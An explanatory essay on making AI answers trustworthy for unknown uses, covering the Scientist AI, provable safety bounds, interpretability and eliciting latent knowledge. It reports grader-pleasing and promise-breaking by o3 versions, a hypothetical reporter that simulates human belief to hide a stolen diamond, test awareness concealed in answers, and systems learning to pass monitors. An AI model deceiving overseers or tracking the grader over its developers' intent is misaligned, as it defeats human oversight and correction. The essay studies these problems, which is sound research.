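If nobody knows how a system's answers will be used, its developers could aim for answers that are right for any purpose. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would estimate how probable statements are and explain its estimates, but pursue no goals. People could use it to help with science, vet the actions of AI agents, and research how to build more capable AI safely. Bengio has since founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

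*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory in much more detail. An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so it learns what people write, including their mistakes. The Scientist AI would instead learn from rewritten data. If a website says that a bridge is safe, the data record only that the website made this claim on a certain date. The system then has to assign a probability to the bridge being safe, as part of explaining why the website made the claim. Only direct measurements, proofs and the like enter the data as facts.

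Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten bridges of a certain type are safe, and that a website will call a safe bridge safe 95 per cent of the time and an unsafe one safe half the time. If ten websites independently call a bridge safe, the chance that it is unsafe falls from one in ten to about one in 5,500. If all ten copied the same press release, they count as one claim, and the chance falls only to about one in 18. To tell these cases apart, the system has to consider why the websites made the claim, not just what an eleventh website would probably say.

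The system is trained towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that each statement should have given the data and some initial assumptions. It can answer a question directly, or it can first generate relevant facts and average over whether they are true. The training penalises disagreement between the two answers. Suppose the system puts the chance of a rail strike at 30 per cent, and the chance that a parcel will be late at 80 per cent with a strike and 10 per cent without one. Its direct estimate that the parcel will be late should then be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31 per cent.

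This kind of consistency is useful when the users are unknown, because without it the answer depends on how each user breaks the question down. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests today's leading language models for it, cites earlier findings that such models break even simpler rules, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its denial must add up to 100 per cent. But a consistent answer can still be wrong. If the real chance of a strike were 60 per cent, the chance of the parcel being late would be 52 per cent, not the 31 per cent the system gave.

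Bengio and colleagues also require that training never reward the system for what happens after people act on its answers. The system learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers may not pick one version over another because its forecasts led to better results. The researchers hope this will leave the system with no incentive to steer the world. So far the proposal is only theoretical. For instance, they state what rewriting the data has to achieve but have no finished algorithm for it.

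Even a perfect Scientist AI would sometimes need more than the truth to choose an answer. Suppose depositors read its forecast of whether their bank will fail this month. If it gives a 5 per cent chance, they stay calm, and if it gives 90 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money, so either forecast would be true once published. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) raises this kind of problem and proposes reporting a set of answers, but a depositor who reads "5 or 90 per cent" still has to guess which. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice to the software around the system, which would follow explicit, auditable criteria. Those criteria have to come from somebody's view of what the forecast is for.

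A more general objection is that real systems have limited capacity and cannot estimate every probability equally well. Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough computation the system will hardly ever be confident where the evidence doesn't justify it. But "hardly ever" refers to some range of questions, and a user with an unusual purpose may ask mainly those on which the system is overconfident. The evidence can also be poor. If every inspection of the bridge missed the same crack, the system will rate the bridge as safe as the inspections suggest, even though it is doing exactly what its makers asked.

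### Claiming only a safe bound

Safety may not require a true model. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed combining a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system will meet the specification if the world model holds. The world model can be false in detail, as long as it leaves out no dangerous possibility.

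Suppose a warehouse robot travels at one metre per second and takes half a second to stop. In its world model, a person can move in any direction at up to three metres per second. The robot and a person can then close a gap of at most (1 + 3) × 0.5 = 2 metres while the robot brakes, so the robot is safe if it always brakes when someone comes within two metres. This model describes people poorly, since hardly anyone in a warehouse moves like that. A model in which everyone walks at 1.2 metres per second would usually be closer to the truth, but it would let the robot wait to brake until the gap was 1.1 metres, and the robot would eventually hit someone who was running.

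The two-metre rule protects people whatever the robot is fetching, so the approach is attractive when the tasks are unknown. In Parker's terms, the model has to be adequate for one purpose, ruling out harm, and that purpose stays the same when the tasks change.

The weak point is the claim that the model leaves out nothing dangerous. If a child rides through the warehouse on a scooter at five metres per second, the child may get hurt even though the proof is valid. The engineers could widen the model to allow for this, but each addition restricts the robot's movement further, and if the model allowed for people appearing anywhere at any moment, the robot could never move. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that we should not expect strong proofs about how AI systems will behave in the physical world, but at best proofs about rough approximations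 of that behaviour over short periods.

His doubts matter less in a warehouse, where engineers know most of what can go wrong, than for a general assistant that might advise a chemist one minute and an investor the next. A developer who can't list the assistant's uses can't list its dangers either. Nor can the developer rely on the assistant's competence to make up for this, since an agent can be competent without having learned how likely rare events are.

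Some later researchers have tried to use probabilities instead of a complete list. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging an action by an alarming theory that is still plausible given the evidence. Suppose an AI agent at a chemical plant wants to open a valve. One theory, with a probability of 95 per cent, puts the chance of an explosion at 0.1 per cent. Another, with a probability of 5 per cent, puts it at 40 per cent. The average is about 2 per cent, which a plant with a limit of 3 per cent would accept. A cautious check uses the 40 per cent and refuses. This protects the plant if the alarming theory is true, but it also blocks many harmless actions. The plant remains unprotected if the true theory is worse than any included in the check.

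The 2026 paper on the Scientist AI adds a bound on what training itself might produce. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind a filter that blocks answers it rates as harmful, it would make some specified harm too likely. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

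They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. Suppose a disaster requires the predictor to underestimate the danger in 20 separate questions, and a randomly chosen predictor has a one in four chance of doing so in each. If the errors are independent, all 20 occur in about one predictor in a trillion. Even if training made such predictors a million times more common, the chance of getting one would be about one in a million.

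The result in this example depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. If all 20 questions depend on whether a certain chemical is explosive, a single mistake about the chemical produces all 20 errors, and the share of dangerous predictors is closer to one in four. Bengio and colleagues' reasons for expecting small values of C and R are arguments about how training should behave, not measurements of a working system. They also exclude harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data. The bound is meant for a predictor that misleads people systematically, so it does not cover the scooter case.

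### Looking inside

Hausman's buyer wants to see under the hood because she cannot test the car on every journey. Interpretability researchers similarly try to look inside neural networks. The most ambitious version of this work would divide a network into understandable parts and explain how they work together to produce its behaviour. Anyone with such an account could identify the system's world model and judge whether it suited a new use.

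The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, long sought a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but this proved difficult to obtain. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has largely turned to research that could help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

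Urgency is part of the reason for the change. People can often follow what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but that reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

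A less complete method, translating a network's internal activity into text, has been more successful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One receives the numbers that make up the activity at some point in the network and describes them in words. The other receives only the words and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards both copies according to how closely the rebuilt numbers match the originals. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions showed that the model had sometimes registered that it was being tested without mentioning this in its answers.

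This training directly rewards only descriptions from which the other copy can rebuild the numbers, whether or not they are true. Suppose the activity represents that the user works in a hospital, and the description always reads "the user is a nurse". If the second copy has learned to turn that phrase back into the right numbers, both copies are fully rewarded. The descriptions are then adequate for rebuilding the numbers but may mislead a person who reads them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings by independent methods. Lindsey's team already uses tools of this kind to monitor deployed models, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

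Such methods are better at showing that a world model includes something than that it lacks it. If researchers find that a system keeps track of the load on a bridge, they have learned something they could not have learned from any number of correct answers. If they don't find it, they may have looked in the wrong place or for the wrong concept. The researchers who found forces inside a network trained on orbits knew which forces to look for. Monitoring also covers only activity that occurs, so it can reveal little about how the system would represent a disaster that has never come up.

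### When nobody can check the answer

Developers train AI systems by rewarding answers that pass a check, such as a person's judgement or an automatic test. This is a problem for all four approaches, because people most need a system's knowledge when they cannot check its answers.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences. It predicts what the security camera would show after different sequences of actions, then carries out a sequence whose video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system can predict the reassuring video only if something inside it represents the trick, and the owners would like to ask it whether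 the diamond is really there.

They could add a component that answers questions, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter. People train it on simple cases in which they are sure what happened, and hope that it will also answer honestly in hard ones. But training could produce either of two reporters:

- A direct translator puts what the system has worked out into human terms. If the system represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and reports whether it lies in the vault or in a thief's bag.
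- A human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and reports that.

In the simple cases, people's beliefs are correct, so the translator and the simulator give identical answers and training cannot distinguish them. In the picture case, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

The problem is worse when people mislabel some of the examples. Suppose they label 10,000 simple cases and get 50 wrong. The translator gives the true answer each time, so it agrees with 99.5 per cent of the labels, while the simulator reproduces the mistakes and agrees with all of them. Training that rewards agreement will favour the simulator, and more careful training of the same kind will do so more reliably.

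The human simulator is adequate if its purpose is to give answers that the checkers accept. It does this in every case, including those where the checkers are mistaken, which are exactly the cases where the translator fails. But the diamond's owners want to find out where the diamond is, and the simulator is inadequate for that purpose. They cannot show this by scoring its answers in the hard cases, because they would score them against their own beliefs. Using truth as the standard instead does not solve this problem if the owners can apply it only through the same checks.

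Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this argument. If the checker makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that does as well as possible in all circumstances will simulate the checker. If the checker makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. The proof covers methods that have no preference among systems that perform equally well. It shows that such training cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not show that the training will usually fail. Christiano and colleagues also thought it unclear which reporter training would find.

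### Does this affect the Scientist AI?

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems without goals, such as the Scientist AI. Its designers answer that, although no human grades its claims about hidden facts, the probability it gives to "the bridge is safe" has to help explain the measurements and the claims in its data, and to agree with its other probabilities. An explanation that merely sounded good would usually conflict with the data or the other probabilities and be penalized.

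This makes a false report harder to maintain, but consistency alone doesn't settle what the system means by "safe". It might take the sentence to mean "a competent engineer would call the bridge safe". That reading also explains what engineers write, and it would be consistent as long as competent engineers are. The two readings differ if the bridge has a flaw that no engineer could detect. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually give simpler explanations than opinions, because one fact about the bridge can explain both what people say about it and how its beams bend. That is plausible for bridges, where there are measurements to explain, but less so for subjects where almost all the data are things people have said. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem. The other paper also identifies it, and the two papers share an author, Francis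 Rhys Ward.

### Siding with the grader

The human simulator began as a thought experiment, but there is now evidence that training can make real systems follow the checker. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training. This training rewarded success at tasks and included no safety training. The researchers wanted to know whether the versions did what their developers wanted or what the grader (the automatic process that scores answers) would reward. The two normally coincide, so a version's behaviour does not show which one it is following.

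They separated the two by training copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. Another copy's documents swapped these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

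| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% |
| Later version | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behaviour depended far more on the grader's supposed preferences. When the grader rewarded honesty, the later version kept its promise 91 per cent of the time and the earlier one 76 per cent. A tester who saw only these results, in the right-hand column, would mistake the later version for the more trustworthy of the two.

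Højmark and colleagues checked the method on other models that they had trained to please a known party, such as users or the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They also applied it to an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On questions of programming style, the grader's supposed preference shifted that model's choices by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before that training.

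These results come from a few programming tasks and from versions of o3 without safety training, so released models may behave differently. They also concern a model's actions, not its reports about the world. A model that breaks a promise to please its grader differs from a reporter that simulates a human, but both do well by tracking the check instead of what it was meant to measure. The study shows that training can strengthen that tendency while scores improve.

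### What the checks can still do

The difficulty is smaller when outcomes soon show whether the model was right. If a drug company uses a model to choose which participants can go home, it will soon learn how many of them had the dangerous reaction, and so whether the model predicts well or had merely impressed the assessors. Fixing the use in advance therefore works best for uses like this one, and helps much less with a system approved to advise on the effects of a treatment over thirty years.

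A safe bound depends on a judgement that the world model leaves out no danger. If an AI system helps write the world model and its developers reward it when reviewers find no gaps, it may learn to produce models whose gaps reviewers cannot find. The verifier won't catch these gaps, because it takes the world model as given.

Examining the network's internal activity has an advantage here, since the proof by Friedl and colleagues concerns training that depends only on behaviour. The proof would not cover a method that could distinguish translation from simulation in that activity. But if developers also train the system to produce activity that passes such a monitor, the monitor becomes another check that the system can learn to pass. They would probably do better to keep some of their monitors out of training.

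Testers can also construct cases in which they know more than the usual checkers do. They could replace the diamond with a fake good enough to fool anyone watching the video, then ask the reporter where the diamond is. A reporter that simulates the usual viewers would fail. But if the developers then added such cases to the training, a reporter that simulated the testers would pass, and it would still mislead everyone about tricks the testers had not thought of. The system must also not recognise the test. When Højmark and colleagues openly presented GPT-5.5 with a conflict between a grader and a user, it identified the situation as a test and sided with the user.
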